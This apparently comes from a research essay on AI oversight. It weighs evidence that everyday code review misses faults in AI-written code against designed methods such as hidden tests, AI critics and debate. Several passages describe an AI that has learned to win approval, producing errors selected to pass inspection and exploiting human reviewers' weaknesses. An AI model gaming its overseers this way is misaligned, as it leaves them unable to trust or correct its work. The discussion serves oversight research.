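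### How workplace review differs from designed oversight

Companies pay developers mainly to deliver software, whereas an overseer could earn a bonus for every fault found, which is a good reason to expect more careful checking. But Wen and colleagues paid students $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, and the students still approved nearly half of the wrong programs from the trained model. A bonus can make developers more attentive, but they still need to know that MD5 is unsafe. None of the coding studies paid some people to ship code and others to find faults in it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

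People can run code to check it, so they may miss even more errors in a research plan or a policy proposal that nobody can test in an afternoon. This is a serious argument for pessimism, but the security experiments mostly concern faults that ordinary running does not reveal, so being able to run the code gave the developers little help. Software is also hard to check in ways that a short argument isn't, since one change may affect distant parts of a program with a million lines.

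Designers of oversight can also use tests more effectively than a hurried developer does. A company could check an agent's changes with hidden tests, as Biolo and colleagues do. Hidden tests would help less with questions such as whether a feature should exist, because nobody can write a conclusive test for them.

Workplace results are too optimistic as a guide to supervising an AI that has learned to win approval, because few of the errors workers encountered were selected to pass inspection. The difference is one of degree, since developers already train coding models to pass tests and please users. Some of the errors that professionals now see may have survived this training because they were hard to notice.

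### Weak review does not imply failed oversight

There is fairly good evidence that ordinary workplace review is weak oversight of AI, but that is different from showing that carefully designed methods would fail. Detailed review has not kept up with output at some companies, and developers in experiments often accept dangerous faults. However, none of the studies measured the share of faults that professional reviewers catch in their own company's code, and the extra comments at the firms Chen and Stratton studied could mean that reviewers there were catching many of them.

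The second claim does not follow from the first. A developer who approves an agent's change after a quick look has no opposing AI, hidden tests or measured error rate, and usually no reward for finding a fault, so that developer's failure shows what happens without these safeguards.

Pessimists can reply that the same people will make the final decision under any method. Developers who could not recognise an unsafe hash after a warning may not recognise a sound criticism of it either. People have adopted wrong AI answers and favoured debaters who used rhetorical tricks. A stronger AI could exploit these weaknesses more effectively, and Engels's results suggest that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. The companies that would run these methods also face the pressure to save time that weakened ordinary review.

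Optimists can point out that design changes have already improved results. CriticGPT helped contractors find more bugs, people judged facts better when they saw evidence without a verdict, and debate helped human judges where consultancy did not. AI critics can also improve along with the models they criticise. People don't need to understand everything an AI does if a critic can reduce a dispute to one claim they can check, such as whether a discount code stops working at 4 p.m.

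The optimistic case is strong enough to show that poor code review does not by itself mean oversight will fail. But it combines results from different tasks, many of them short or judged by AI, and most of these experiments did not use errors that training had selected to get past people. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes either measuring the success rate of human review or stating it openly as an assumption. The same standard should apply to critique and debate. Studies should measure the catch rate and false alarm rate of people using these methods, on the kinds of errors the methods are supposed to stop.
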